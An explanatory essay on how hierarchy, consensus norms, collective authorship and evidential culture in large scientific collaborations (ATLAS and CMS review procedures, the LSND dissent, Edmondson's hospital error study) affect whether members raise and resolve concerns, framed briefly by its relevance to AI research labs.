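# How the organization of large research collaborations affects whether safety concerns get raised

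## Large research collaborations and the problem of raising a concern

A large research collaboration is a team of dozens to thousands of researchers who share instruments, data and publications under common rules. The largest are in particle physics. In 2015 ATLAS and CMS, the two teams that had discovered the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, published a joint paper with 5,154 authors, then a record for a scientific paper, according to *From Lone Genius to Wisdom of the Crowd* (2019), a historical essay from the American Institute of Physics. Work on this scale goes back to the Manhattan Project. Its usual name, "big science", comes from Alvin Weinberg, an administrator at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who warned in 1961 that giant projects might crowd out small ones.

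Members of such teams sometimes come across an anomaly, an observation that does not fit what the team expects or has reported. An anomaly, or a vaguer worry, surfaces when it gets from the person who has it to someone who can act on it. Historians, sociologists and philosophers of science have studied what helps or blocks surfacing, and their work is now relevant to AI companies too. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and on checking whether they do. Much of it happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, in teams that share models, computers and code. In a job posting, *Research Operations, Discovery*, Anthropic describes the most important AI research as big science, which invites comparison with physics.

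### Depending on work one cannot check

For *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) asked William Bugg, one of 99 authors on a physics paper of three and a half pages, how the team had produced it. The paper reported how often a beam of photons creates particles containing charm quarks. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, after a similar effort on the equipment. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 events and ended with 47 usable ones. A few people drafted the text, and the team met to argue over it. Even so, many of the authors would not know how the group had reached a given number in their own paper.

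The philosopher Hardwig used letters to show the structure of such knowledge. A knows that *m*. B knows that *n*. C knows that A knows *m*, and that *m* implies *o*. D knows that B knows *n*, that C knows *o*, and that *n* and *o* together imply *p*. E knows only that D knows *p*. Nobody in the chain has all the evidence for *p*. If A has made a mistake about *m*, the case for *p* fails, and E, who may be the one presenting *p* at a conference, cannot see the mistake. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen similarly argues in *Some garbage in gold out* that no one person will understand in detail the whole chain of evidence for the Higgs boson, which depends on a lot of specialized software that no doubt contains bugs.

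Hardwig also argues that a layperson may raise an objection with an expert but must rationally accept the expert's verdict on it, since only someone with the expert's training can tell whether the objection is any good. Almost everyone in a large collaboration is an expert on one part of the work and a layperson on the rest. A detector specialist who suspects a flaw in the statistics therefore has good reason to defer to the statisticians, even though the statisticians may be wrong. Hardwig allows exceptions where the layperson has grounds to think the expert is biased, covering for colleagues or giving way to social pressure. How often those grounds exist depends a good deal on how a team is organized.

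### From noticing to a changed decision

Surfacing a concern takes four steps: someone notices a possible problem, they tell another person, someone with the competence or authority to judge the concern examines it, and the result is able to change what the group does. Many concerns are mistaken, and a team that examines one properly and rejects it for good reasons has not failed.

Someone has to notice a problem, mention it, and be heard, and each of these steps can fail separately. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) opens with a heart-surgery patient who had a bag of lidocaine, a heart-rhythm drug, hung in place of heparin, which prevents clots. At least six health professionals had been responsible for the patient before an evening nurse saw the mistake. Guaranteeing them a right to speak would not have helped, because they hadn't noticed anything wrong.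 In other cases, everyone sees the problem but nobody mentions it, or an engineer mentions it repeatedly to managers who have no time.

The later stages of handling a concern also affect what people say next time. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, summarizes a study of its survey data on hospital staff. In the study, organizational learning and feedback about errors were the factors most closely associated with a perception that colleagues often report errors. Perceptions are weak evidence of behavior, but feedback plausibly encourages reporting, because someone who never learned what became of their last report has little reason to file another.

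### Hierarchy, consensus norms and collective authorship

In a hierarchical collaboration, some members decide what others may publish or present. *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (Galison, Doboszewski and colleagues, 2023), a white paper on how to organize the successor to the telescope network that made the first picture of a black hole, gives ATLAS and CMS as partial examples. Their committees decide which papers appear and which members speak at which conference, and the collaborations deal with dissent internally before publishing. However, the white paper also cites an analysis of more than 20,000 emails from the internal lists of a major particle physics collaboration, which found that communication there was less hierarchical than in most comparable networks. Members of such a team may find it fairly easy to raise a concern, even where only a few committees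 can change a decision.

In *Undiscovering Quark-gluon Plasma*, the nuclear physicist Thomas Trainor (2026) calls large accelerator collaborations "inherently pyramidal". He had co-convened a working group in STAR, an experiment at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. He reports that management increasingly resisted the group's papers and conference talks as its results diverged from the accepted view, while results that supported that view got prompt publication and prominent talks. This is one dissenter's account, and it disputes a discovery that his field regards as established. Managers might have acted as he describes because they were burying a correct result, or because internal review, in which other members check a result before outsiders see it, had found flaws in his group's work. Low rank was not his difficulty, since he had sat on STAR's governing council.

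A consensus norm is a rule or habit by which a group speaks only when its members agree, or appear to. Many journals impose a mild version by requiring every author to endorse every part of a paper. Dang (2023), in *Minority Reports*, argues that the group usually ends up stating only the minimum that everyone can accept, and that evidence known to only some members is left out. A scientist who cannot accept the result can take her name off the paper or leave the collaboration.

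Some groups explicitly allow members to publish dissent. The Many Smiles Collaboration, in which 21 laboratories tested whether facial expressions influence emotions, recruited both believers and critics and agreed beforehand that dissenters could publish their opinions as a supplement. Nobody needed to, because the main text could accommodate the disagreements. The US National Institutes of Health ran expert panels from 1977 to 2013 that also allowed minority reports. The panels produced more than 160 reports but, by Dang's account, only three minority reports. The count alone is not enough to tell whether the experts mostly agreed or whether formal permission does little to overcome the habit of agreeing.

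Under collective authorship, every qualifying member is listed as an author of every paper, regardless of who did the work. Particle physicists list the names alphabetically, so the paper announcing the Higgs boson is cited under the name of Georges Aad, who was a relatively junior physicist at the time. The practice gives each member a stake in every claim and therefore some standing to object. It also spreads responsibility very thin. AIP asks who is responsible for a mistake in a paper with thousands of authors, and has no ready answer. Withdrawing one's name also has little effect when 5,000 others remain.

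### Closed and open evidential cultures

Teams also differ in when they let outsiders see a doubtful result. Collins (1998), in *The meaning of data*, a sociological study based on interviews and conversations with physicists, introduced a distinction between open and closed evidential cultures. A laboratory with an open culture releases results early and lets other scientists judge them, while one with a closed culture holds them back until it is sure. Collins contrasted the "evidential collectivism" of an Italian laboratory, which leaves the scientific community to settle what a result means, with the "evidential individualism" of an American one, which takes that responsibility itself. Collectivism here goes with openness, which can confuse readers who associate the word with group discipline.

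The groups were looking for gravitational waves with resonant bars, heavy metal cylinders that a passing wave would set ringing very faintly. A single bar cannot establish a detection, because noise also makes it ring. Physicists therefore compare the records of two bars at different time delays, count the coincidences at each delay, and look for an excess at zero delay. Collins points out that the partners have not even a disputed finding until they combine their data, so groups with different customs had to agree on a common one. Frascati in Italy and Perth in Australia were willing to publish such results earlier than Louisiana State University was. Louisiana responded by making blinding compulsory. It put its data on a loop with 999 false starting points, so that a partner could not tell which alignment was real while still choosing how to do the analysis.

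Money and standing also contributed to the quarrel. LIGO, a much larger and more expensive detector project, was then trying to establish itself in the field. Collins found that the evidential cultures matched the institutions the groups worked in.

Open and closed laboratories differ mainly in who hears about their results and can therefore raise a concern. If a laboratory publishes early, a rival may well think of a doubt that one of the laboratory's own members has kept quiet about, though some public false alarms will also result. A closed laboratory has only its internal review to catch such doubts. A company can also be closed for commercial or security reasons, in which case its silence about a result doesn't indicate how sure it is.

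### Two views of dissent

Dissent, a member's stated disagreement with a result or decision that the group is about to adopt, has drawbacks as well as uses. Galison and colleagues begin with the case for consensus. Competent people with the same evidence should tend to reach the same conclusion, the public more readily accepts a claim on which scientists agree, and lobbyists exploit any sign of disagreement among them. There is also a mathematical argument, Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of judging a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently. A majority vote will then be right about 98 percent of the time. If 100 of them simply follow the remaining one, the vote will be unanimous but will be right only 60 percent of the time.

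The whole argument therefore depends on independence, which close collaboration reduces. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) describes a trade-off in which, as scientists share data, methods and collaborators, they trust one another's findings more but those findings become less likely to replicate. Galison and colleagues add that enforcing consensus from above can discourage deliberation and create a false appearance of agreement, and they recommend that the new collaboration not do so. They also cite modeling work in which less connected communities were more likely to converge on the truth but took longer, and they suggest that the telescope's isolated imaging teams may have benefited in this way.

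The opposing view starts from the same dependence that Hardwig described. In the conference abstract *Applying Epidemiological Reasoning to Epistemic Dissent in Large-Scale Scientific Collaborations*, Muhr (2026) argues that dissent can become corrosive in highly interdependent teams, which need stability and trust to coordinate their work. Muhr proposes to study dissent as epidemiologists study disease in a population, with risk factors, protective factors and modes of transmission, so that a team can spot emerging dissent and engage with it before conflicts escalate. The proposal is theoretical and reports no data. Muhr wants to separate legitimate critique from the damaging kind, but this is hard to do early on, when a correct worry and a mistaken one can look alike and spread by the same routes. A manager can't tell which kind a worry is by watching it spread.

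A computer model gives some support to both sides. In *Does it Harm Science to Suppress Dissenting Evidence?*, Coates simulated scientific communities in which someone hides dissenting evidence. Hiding it usually harmed the community's knowledge, even when one member was deliberately producing biased dissent, but it let the scientists reach a correct consensus sooner. The model leaves out careers and grudges, and with them much of what makes dissent corrosive in Muhr's sense. Still, together with the work on less connected communities, it suggests that much of the harm from dissent is delay, and that the case for limiting dissent is strongest when a decision cannot wait.

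### What a count of reported problems measures

It would help to know which organizations uncover more of their problems, but this is hard to measure. Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations at Harvard, ran into this difficulty in the hospital study that opens with the lidocaine bag. She expected better-led units to make fewer drug errors. She studied eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors through daily chart reviews, daily visits and confidential reports. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists returned a survey about their units.

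Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and the better-led units had more of them. A unit's error rate had a rank correlation of 0.74 with its members' rating of the nurse manager's coaching, 0.74 with the quality of relationships in the unit, and 0.76 with perceived performance. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two measures put the units in exactly the same order.

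Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends on both the errors people make and their willingness to report them. Several details favor this reading. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and his ranking largely matched the error rates. The correlation with the manager's coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that chart review also found. Harm from drugs that involved no human error showed no relation to how a unit was run.

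The study covered only eight units, however, and a direct survey score for willingness to report correlated only 0.55 with error rates, short of the paper's threshold for significance. Edmondson also says that the data cannot separate real errors from detected ones, so the open units may have made either fewer or more mistakes than the others. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), she stressed that the pattern was local to work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and that wards of the same hospital differed. A general statement about the culture of a hospital or company may therefore be a poor guide to any one team in it.

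A low count of reported problems, then, can mean that a team is careful or that its members are afraid. The best-known cases from science and engineering are also a skewed sample, because people remember them for their outcomes. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 is remembered because seven astronauts died, and the faster-than-light neutrinos of 2011 because physicists announced them publicly and then had to withdraw the claim. A concern that was raised and settled within days leaves little record, and one that nobody voiced, about a fault that never did any harm, leaves none. Famous cases also make dissenters look more reliable than they are, since accounts seldom include those who turned out to be wrong. Such cases can show in detail how a concern stalls between one person and the next, but not how often that happens, or whether it happens more in one kind of organization than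 in another.

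## ATLAS and CMS: how thousands of physicists agree on one paper

ATLAS and CMS each run a detector at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which collides protons at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. In 2011 CMS described each of its papers as the product of more than 2,000 physicists. For the reasons Hardwig gave, few of them can check any one result from end to end, yet nearly all sign it. Both collaborations therefore have long review procedures that give members several chances to object before a paper is submitted to a journal.

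### A result on its way through CMS

Suppose a few CMS physicists want to measure how often the collider produces pairs of top quarks. They present the idea to the conveners, the physicists who coordinate the working group on top quarks and decide whether the analysis goes ahead. The topic and the names of the people working on it then go into a database that every CMS member can search. Over the following months, the analysts report regularly to the working group. At this stage, an objection is usually just a question from a colleague in a meeting. The conveners have the most power over what happens to it, because they decide when the work is ready to move on.

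When they are satisfied, they call a pre-approval meeting. The analysts share their material with the whole collaboration at least a week beforehand, and one of them gives a talk at the meeting. Discussion can get heated. CMS wrote in 2011 that "no punches are pulled", and suggested that members are tough because they will have to sign the paper themselves.

Responsibility then passes from the working group to an Analysis Review Committee, which typically has three members. Under the constitution that CMS (2015) adopted, the physics coordinators and the chair of the Publications Committee appoint it jointly, because a result needs two approvals, one for the physics and one for the paper. Before the analysts can seek approval, they must answer every question from the meeting and from the committee and make any necessary changes. They therefore cannot ignore a question asked in time and wait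 for the person who asked it to lose interest. However, the committee judges whether the answer is good enough, and the person who asked may still disagree.

The approval talk is announced two weeks ahead, and the analysts freeze their documentation at that point so that everyone judges the same version. At the talk, members ask questions again, the physics coordinator listens for points that need more scrutiny, and the committee either approves the analysis or asks for more work. Once the physics is approved, CMS may release a summary for a conference even if the paper is unfinished. A later doubt may then concern a result that outsiders have already seen, which probably makes it more awkward to raise.

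The draft paper also goes to everyone who will sign it, including some people who have left CMS, for comment on the text and the physics. *Behind the scenes of the CMS experiment's 1000th paper*, an article in the particle physics magazine Symmetry, describes a case where readers who knew little about the topic helped. The analysts had dealt quickly with their review committee's questions, but comments from colleagues outside their specialty then made them realize that their results allowed a misleading interpretation they had not considered. They responded to every comment, reworked the paper and spent another month in review. Non-specialists are well placed to find a fault like this one, in how a paper presents its result, but a mistake deep in the statistics would have been much harder for them to see.

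Once the whole text has had a last reading and the Publications Committee has consented, the paper goes to a journal, whose anonymous referees treat it like any other. CERN has its own check before submission, in which it can approve the paper, ask for more refereeing, or hold it while consulting the collaboration's management. But CERN does not normally expect to referee papers from large collaborations that have a thorough internal procedure, so almost all the checking before submission takes place inside CMS.

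*A continuous integration and web framework* (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar process at ATLAS. An Editorial Board reviews the analysis and decides whether it is worth publishing in the proposed form. The draft then goes to the whole collaboration twice. Members discuss the first round of comments at an approval meeting, and a second meeting closes the text to further editing. The chair of the Publication Committee signs off, and then the Spokesperson, who leads the collaboration and is ultimately responsible for the quality of its results, makes a final review. The second circulation also lets members who commented on the first draft see whether the analysts changed anything. Such feedback may encourage further comments, as it seems to in hospitals.

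### When a member still disagrees

Most objections should end in a better draft or a satisfied objector. A working group of the International Union of Pure and Applied Physics, with members from the major particle physics collaborations, described how such teams handle authorship. Its *Report by the Working Group on Authorship in Large Scientific Collaborations* (Aihara, Foa and colleagues, 2005) says the teams make a significant effort to have the main authors address criticism and "convince everybody" that the conclusions are sound and the stated errors large enough. At its best, the consensus norm makes analysts persuade their colleagues before publishing in their names.

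A critic may fail to persuade colleagues, and the CMS constitution's rules on publication give no single member a veto. The Publications Committee settles conflicts involving the authors, a referee or the review committee, and reports to the Collaboration Board, where the member institutions are represented. The Publications Committee also steers papers to publication, and its chair helped choose the reviewers, so a critic who takes a dispute there does not get entirely new judges.

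A critic can still refuse to sign the paper. At CMS, an author who wants to do this informs the chair of the Authorship Committee, and the rule does not require a reason. The paper then appears as planned, without that author's name. Readers would have to compare author lists to notice, and even then could not tell whether the missing physicist had disagreed, changed jobs or forgotten to renew a registration. Aihara and colleagues call refusing to sign "rare and not encouraged", although some physicists at two American experiments, LSND and CDF, did so to express dissent.

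Belle, an experiment in Japan with close to 300 scientists at the time, reversed the default. Before each paper went out, eligible members had to state on a web page that they had read the paper and agreed with it, that they had read it and disagreed, or that they had not contributed enough to sign. After four years, about half of those eligible were signing a typical paper. Every signature is therefore deliberate, and every member has a routine chance to record a disagreement without having to write to a committee chair on their own initiative. But the published list omits both dissenters and people who contributed too little, so outsiders cannot tell from it how many members objected. Aihara and colleagues noted that the scheme relies on members' honesty, and expected it to do little to reveal individual contributions in teams the size of ATLAS or CMS.

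A CMS member who disagrees with the collaboration has few ways to make the case to outsiders. CMS must approve any material based on its raw data or software before outsiders see it. Smaller groups of members may publish a paper using CMS data only if it relies on information CMS has already published. In extraordinary cases, the Spokesperson and the chair of the Collaboration Board may tell a journal's editors that CMS does not endorse a submitted paper. These rules keep half-checked claims out of the literature, and they make CMS a closed evidential culture in Collins's sense. But if the internal review wrongly dismisses a doubt about unpublished data, the person who raised it cannot easily show outsiders why the review was wrong.

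### Agreement that begins before there are data

The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina argued in *How Superorganisms Change* (1995) that physicists settle much of what they will later agree on when they found a collaboration, long before they draft a paper. Their choices of detector technology, participating groups and the kind of data to collect make possible results that the rest of the field will find hard to ignore. She studied CERN experiments that came before those at the LHC.

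Knorr-Cetina compared such a collaboration to a superorganism, the biologists' term for a colony of ants, bees or termites that functions as a unit. The comparison is limited to a few features. Collaborations form for a task, disband when it is done and give rise to successors, and their members cooperate closely without much central command. The detector's needs determine the pace of work, because the people who look after its parts can see what needs doing. No legal framework allows a collaboration to act against a member who fails to deliver, so it relies on trust. Members expect to work together for decades, and perhaps on the next experiment too, which gives them a strong reason to be reliable. She also noted that, unlike a honeybee, which cannot survive alone, a physicist can leave for industry or a smaller field and may earn more there.

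Within the collaboration, knowledge is credited to the group rather than to individuals. A physicist at a conference speaks for the whole team, and a graph may label results with the names of experiments where another science would use the names of people. Knorr-Cetina reproduced one such graph from a 1990 CERN report, which shows measurements by UA2, a CERN experiment, beside those of CDF, an experiment near Chicago. She described the procedures behind these practices as playing down individuals and hiding their conflicts and competition.

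This arrangement can make some concerns easier to raise. The teams she studied reported constantly on the state of their equipment, simulations and measurements, naming each part and its properties in detail, so a member could describe a calibration fault as a fact about the detector without accusing anyone. Doubts about the experiment's design are harder to act on. By the time the first draft of a paper circulates, the detector is in place and the teams have chosen what to record, and comments on the paper cannot easily reopen those choices. Members can also be reluctant to be seen disturbing the trust that keeps the team together.

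ATLAS today is more formal than the experiments Knorr-Cetina described. For *Organizational complexity in big science* (2022), Merz and Sorgner interviewed 30 ATLAS members: 15 senior scientists, six postdoctoral researchers and nine doctoral students. The interviewees typically called the collaboration bureaucratic. One senior scientist recalled that earlier experiments chose a physics coordinator by exchanging opinions and voting, whereas ATLAS has a search committee, a shortlist and a proper election. Interviewees complained about the number of approval steps but credited the procedures with keeping order.

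Merz and Sorgner argue that the bureaucracy protects participation. In a team of thousands, informal decisions would favor members with the best personal networks, while written procedures and rotating committee seats help other members take part. A doctoral student at a distant university may never meet the leading analysts informally, but gets the same draft and the same deadline for comments as everyone else. The procedures do not always work, though. When the rules for choosing conference speakers turn up no one willing to travel, members make informal arrangements or ask the management to approve someone else.

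### What colleagues say about a physicist

Anyone can comment on a draft, but a comment may also affect the commenter's career. In most sciences, a list of publications shows roughly what a person has done. Experimental particle physicists all have much the same list, so Aihara and colleagues considered such lists unusable for judging them and observed that employers rely on "more subjective recommendations" instead. Jeremy Birnholtz, who interviewed physicists in this community about authorship and credit, also found that when everyone signs every paper, a physicist's reputation depends on what colleagues inside the collaboration say.

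Criticizing an analysis can improve a physicist's reputation within the collaboration. For example, a postdoctoral researcher might suspect that the analysts have underestimated a background, the ordinary events that mimic the signal. If she shows this convincingly at a pre-approval meeting, influential colleagues will see a contribution that the author list doesn't record. CMS often asks its senior members to suggest people for review committees, so a reputation for careful reading may also lead to a position with some authority.

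If she is wrong, the same audience sees it. If she is right shortly before a big conference, some of the colleagues who lose time may later be asked what she is like to work with. A rough calculation shows how these risks can keep her quiet when she is unsure. Let *p* be her probability of being right, *G* what she gains if she is, and *L* what she loses if she isn't. On purely selfish grounds, she should speak only if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, so *p* must exceed *L*/(*G* + *L*). If she loses three times as much from a mistaken objection as she gains from a correct one, she needs to be more than 75 percent sure. The collaboration would want her to speak up when she is much less sure than that. When an objection takes a day to check and the error would spoil a major paper, it may be worth raising even if it has only a one in ten chance of being right.

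The numbers are invented, and people also speak up out of curiosity or conscience. Still, the calculation suggests that depending on colleagues' opinions deters people from raising vague, early worries more than well-supported ones. It should also deter doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers more than professors with permanent posts, who have less to lose. A collaboration could lower *L* by treating mistaken questions as a normal part of review, which is roughly what a fixed comment period does.

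Some of the people who hear a junior member's objection also have direct power over that member. In an answer to questions about its organization, ATLAS reported that a survey by its Early Career Scientists Board found members reasonably satisfied with the transparency of elected positions, but not always with that of posts filled at an individual's discretion, such as subgroup convener and analysis contact. These posts make young physicists more visible. At CMS, a member qualifies as an author after a year in the collaboration and several months of service work, provided the member's institute has paid its share of the running costs, if applicable. According to CMS's *Paper Tool Management Website*, the head of the member's local team can still change the new author's status to "Author No". There may be good administrative reasons for this rule, and it is not evidence that any team leader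 has used it against a critic, but it gives junior members another reason to stay on good terms with the head of their team.

### Who feels heard

A survey of young particle physicists gives some idea of how they experience all this. Early-career researchers organized it to gather evidence for a submission to the body that plans the field's future in Europe. It ran from 18 December 2024 to 27 January 2025 and drew 936 responses, 804 of them from people who worked or studied at European institutes and either had no permanent post or had finished their doctorate less than ten years before. Arling, Burgman and colleagues (2025), in *Early Career Researcher Input to the European Strategy for Particle Physics Update*, fixed their rules of analysis before they looked at the answers, and would report a difference between two answers only if it was at least twice the statistical uncertainty.

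Of the respondents, 81 percent felt heard in their local research group and 54 percent in their collaboration. Bhattacharya (2025), in *Early Career Issues in Particle Physics*, interprets the gap as a disconnect between the local environment and the larger institutions that run the field. The share who felt heard in their collaboration was 42 percent in the large LHC collaborations, 60 percent in neutrino experiments, and 69 percent in fixed-target experiments, which fire a beam at a stationary target.

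A 27-point gap among some 800 people is far too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear. A local group may have a dozen members who meet every week, and most people would expect to be listened to more there than among thousands. The comparison between experiments is more informative, because every figure in it is about the collaboration rather than the local group, and the largest teams have the lowest figure. But those teams differ from the others in more than size, for instance in the length of their projects and the competition for posts. The figures for the smaller fields are also less certain. Only about a fifth of the respondents, or some 160 people, worked in the five areas that the organizers classed as beyond colliders, which include neutrino and fixed-target experiments. If 40 of them worked on fixed-target experiments, the statistical uncertainty on the 69 percent would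 be about seven points either way.

The question measures whether respondents felt heard, so it does not show how many had ever doubted a result, whether they told anyone or what happened next. The survey was mainly about careers and strategy, and a physicist might feel unheard about short contracts, conference talks or the choice of the next collider but still get a full answer to every comment on a draft. Another might feel heard in a group that listens politely and changes nothing. The survey did not include senior members, so it cannot show how much of the dissatisfaction comes from being young. The organizers sent it through as many mailing lists as they could and wrote again to underrepresented communities, but people with a grievance may still have been more likely to respond.

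Even so, a sense of not being heard plausibly affects whether people bother to speak. In the same survey, 89 percent intended to stay in particle physics, but only 45 percent thought their prospects of doing so were "okay" or "pretty good". Many of them therefore have a high *L* in the calculation above. In 2005, before the LHC had started, Aihara and colleagues asked whether scientific discussion that worked among a few hundred authors could continue in teams of thousands. The survey suggests that such discussion works less well than it should for the majority of the LHC's younger members who did not report feeling heard.

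The email analysis that Galison and colleagues cite found a comparatively flat network. This finding and the previous one can both be true, because an email network will look flat if students and professors exchange technical messages freely, whoever makes the decisions. Worries that people kept to themselves would also be missing from the emails. The analysis is still evidence against the idea that information in a collaboration moves only up and down a chain of command.

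### Many readers and a second detector

Physicists who defend the system can argue that few papers get so much scrutiny. According to CMS, most of its papers are published without major changes after journal review, and its internal checks are strict enough that no journal would reject one. Members have an advantage over outside referees because they know the detector and can look at the internal documentation. Even if only 1% of 2,000 signatories read a draft closely, it would have 20 careful readers, several times as many as a journal usually provides.

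The journals' verdict is weaker evidence than it looks, because a referee who has only the manuscript cannot find a mistake in the data or the software. It is also unclear how many collaborators read each paper closely. Belle and its American rival BaBar were once publishing a hundred journal and conference papers a year, and Aihara and colleagues wrote at the time that very few of the authors, if any, had read and understood them all. When thousands of people may comment, each can assume that someone better qualified will. The small review committee partly solves this, because its members cannot leave the job to others. But the analysts and their internal reviewers depend on the same detector and largely on the same calibrations, so a fault in either could mislead everyone.

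CERN has two large general-purpose detectors at the LHC partly to deal with this. ATLAS and CMS each designed and built their own detector, and different people run them and analyze the data. If a badly calibrated component in one produces a false signal, that signal should not appear in the other's data. The check also works without anyone having to speak up, because a collaboration has to reexamine its result when its rival contradicts it, even if every internal critic has kept quiet or lost the argument.

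Their agreement proves less if they share a mistaken assumption. Galison and colleagues explain that several lines of evidence strengthen a conclusion only if such an assumption is not the reason they agree. In their example from astronomy, different computer simulations of dark matter, the unseen material that surrounds galaxies, predict that its density rises to a sharp peak at a galaxy's center. This conflicts with observations, and some researchers attribute the matching predictions to numerical errors that the simulations share.

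CERN's staff build and operate the collider for both ATLAS and CMS, as Merz and Sorgner describe, so a wrong value for its beam energy would affect both experiments. Physicists in the two teams also compare their data with predictions from the same theories, often using the same simulation programs. Nielsen's point about bugs in the software behind the Higgs discovery applies here, because a bug in a shared program can mislead both teams.

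Adding a second detector reduces the error from each experiment's separate faults, but not the systematic error the experiments share. A systematic error shifts every measurement the same way, so more data do not remove it. Suppose each experiment measures a quantity with a typical error of 4 units that is its own and a systematic error of 3 units that both share. These errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so each experiment has a total error of 5 units. Averaging the two results reduces only the separate part, so the total falls to about 4.1. Even averaging the results of a hundred such detectors would leave it above 3. The shared error also cancels when physicists subtract one result from the other, so even perfect agreement would not show whether it exists.

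Knowing the other team's result can also make an analysis less independent. A strictly independent analysis comes from people who neither share the first group's methods nor know its result. The collaborations present results at conferences, sometimes before the paper is finished, so the second team to study a question may already know the first team's number. It may then search longer for mistakes if its own number differs than if the two agree, which can bring the results closer together than two truly separate attempts would have been.

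Having two experiments protects strongly against faults in one detector or one team's analysis, but much less against errors in the collider, the theory or common software. This check works only on questions that both teams study, and only after the second team has its answer. Until then, it offers little to a member who doubts an unpublished result. CMS requires its members to keep internal information confidential, so a CMS physicist who loses an argument at an approval talk is not free to take the details to a colleague at ATLAS for a second opinion.

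## LSND and CDF: dissent through the author list

In 1995 James Hill, a graduate student on the neutrino experiment LSND at Los Alamos in New Mexico, published a paper that contradicted the one by his own collaboration. In 2008 almost a third of the members of CDF, one of two large experiments at the Tevatron collider near Chicago, left their names off a paper reporting muons that the team could not explain. In both cases members used authorship to disagree publicly, but outsiders could learn much more from Hill's paper than from the missing names.

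### Nine events or five

Neutrinos come in three types: electron, muon and tau. Physicists call a change from one type to another an oscillation. Neutrinos can oscillate only if they have mass, and the standard theory of the time assumed they had none.

LSND was a tank of 167 tons of mineral oil, lined with 1,220 light sensors. It stood 30 meters from a beam stop, a metal block that stopped an accelerator's proton beam. The beam stop gave off about four electron antineutrinos for every 10,000 muon antineutrinos. A surplus of electron antineutrinos in the tank would therefore suggest that some muon antineutrinos had changed type on the way.

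When an electron antineutrino hits a proton in the oil, it produces a positron and a neutron. The positron gives off a flash immediately. About 200 microseconds later, a proton captures the neutron, releasing a gamma ray that produces a second, fainter flash. The analysts looked for these pairs of flashes. Their main difficulty was that cosmic rays and natural radioactivity can imitate one or both flashes. A shield around the tank detected incoming cosmic rays, but it did not cover the bottom because of space and weight limits.

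The collaboration's paper, *Candidate Events in a Search for ν̄μ → ν̄e Oscillations* (Athanassopoulos, Auerbach and colleagues), reported nine pairs where ordinary sources should have produced 2.1 ± 0.3. The probability of an excess this large arising by chance was below one in a thousand. In *Results from the LSND Neutrino Oscillation Search for ν̄μ → ν̄e*, Hill found five pairs where 6.2 ± 1.6 were expected, and so no sign of oscillation.

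### Which choices separated the results

LSND ran for six weeks in 1993 and three and a half months in 1994, and the team changed the electronics and shielding between the runs. Hill considered the two runs incompatible and used only the second, while his colleagues combined them.

The analyses also treated the second flash differently. The collaboration combined the flash's distance from the positron, delay and brightness into a single score and kept only pairs with a high score. This retained 23 percent of real neutron captures and 0.6 percent of accidental pairs. Hill set a separate limit on each quantity, which retained 60 percent of real captures but 12 percent of accidental pairs. His method is simpler to check and keeps more real captures, but it also keeps 20 times as many accidental pairs, which makes a small signal harder to see and helps explain why his expected background was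 three times the collaboration's.

The most disputed choice was how much of the tank to use. Background events were concentrated near the unshielded bottom, and Hill wanted a region where they were rare and evenly spread. He accepted only events at least 50 centimeters from the sensors, and about 1.5 meters from those at the bottom. His colleagues required only 35 centimeters everywhere. Of the 25 pairs Hill had before making his cut, 16 were near the bottom, four were just outside his region, and five were inside it.

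The collaboration printed the position of each of its nine events, so a reader can apply Hill's boundaries to them. Only two lie inside his region. Five are too close to the bottom and two are too close to the other sensors. His region covered a little over half of the tank's usable volume. If oscillation events were spread evenly, about five of the nine should have been inside it, and two or fewer would be there only about 5 percent of the time. This somewhat supports Hill's suspicion that background was getting in from below.

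It is weak support, however, because Hill chose his region partly by looking at events recorded while the beam was on, so he may have drawn a boundary that happened to leave candidates out. Position is also only part of the explanation. When he moved his lower boundary down by 50 centimeters, into a layer that holds four of the nine events, he gained only two candidates. The others must have dated from 1993 or failed another of his cuts.

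Athanassopoulos and colleagues also tested for the problem directly. They compared the positions of their candidate events with what they expected along several directions. They found nothing unusual in the directions most sensitive to background. When they removed the 5 percent of the volume with the worst background, which contained none of the nine events, their estimate of the excess went up.

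The two conclusions were also closer than the event counts suggest, since a true rate of 0.2 percent would have been compatible with both papers. The collaboration estimated that 0.34 percent of the muon antineutrinos had changed type, with a statistical uncertainty of nearly 0.2 percentage points either way. Hill's upper limit, at 90 percent confidence, works out to about 0.3 percent if the oscillation is rapid enough to average out over the length of the tank.

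### How both papers reached print

When the disagreement arose, funding for nuclear science at the accelerator was due to end in September 1995, but the LSND team wanted to run for several more years. According to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Accelerator Group Reports Its Evidence for Neutrino Oscillation* (1995), two of the team's leaders felt they had to present their evidence to a government advisory committee before it settled its long-range plan, although their paper was not ready. The New York Times put the story on its front page on 30 January. The claim was already public by the time members were arguing over the draft, and a retreat would have been embarrassing and perhaps expensive.

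In April the collaboration submitted the paper to Physical Review Letters. Three of its roughly 40 members talked about removing their names, because the uneven spread of candidates through the tank suggested to them that too many were background. Hill went further and submitted his own paper. The two manuscripts arrived at almost the same time, and the editors returned both, suggesting that the collaboration resolve its disagreement.

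A revised version in June included further analysis that satisfied all the dissenters except Hill, according to Physics Today. The journal then published both papers after all. Hill's appeared as *An alternative analysis of the LSND neutrino oscillation search data on ν̄μ→ν̄e*, which makes clear that it is a second analysis of shared data. Its abstract also mentions a possible signal at the edge of the detector's sensitivity, which the earlier abstract did not. Each side had therefore responded to the other's main point before publication.

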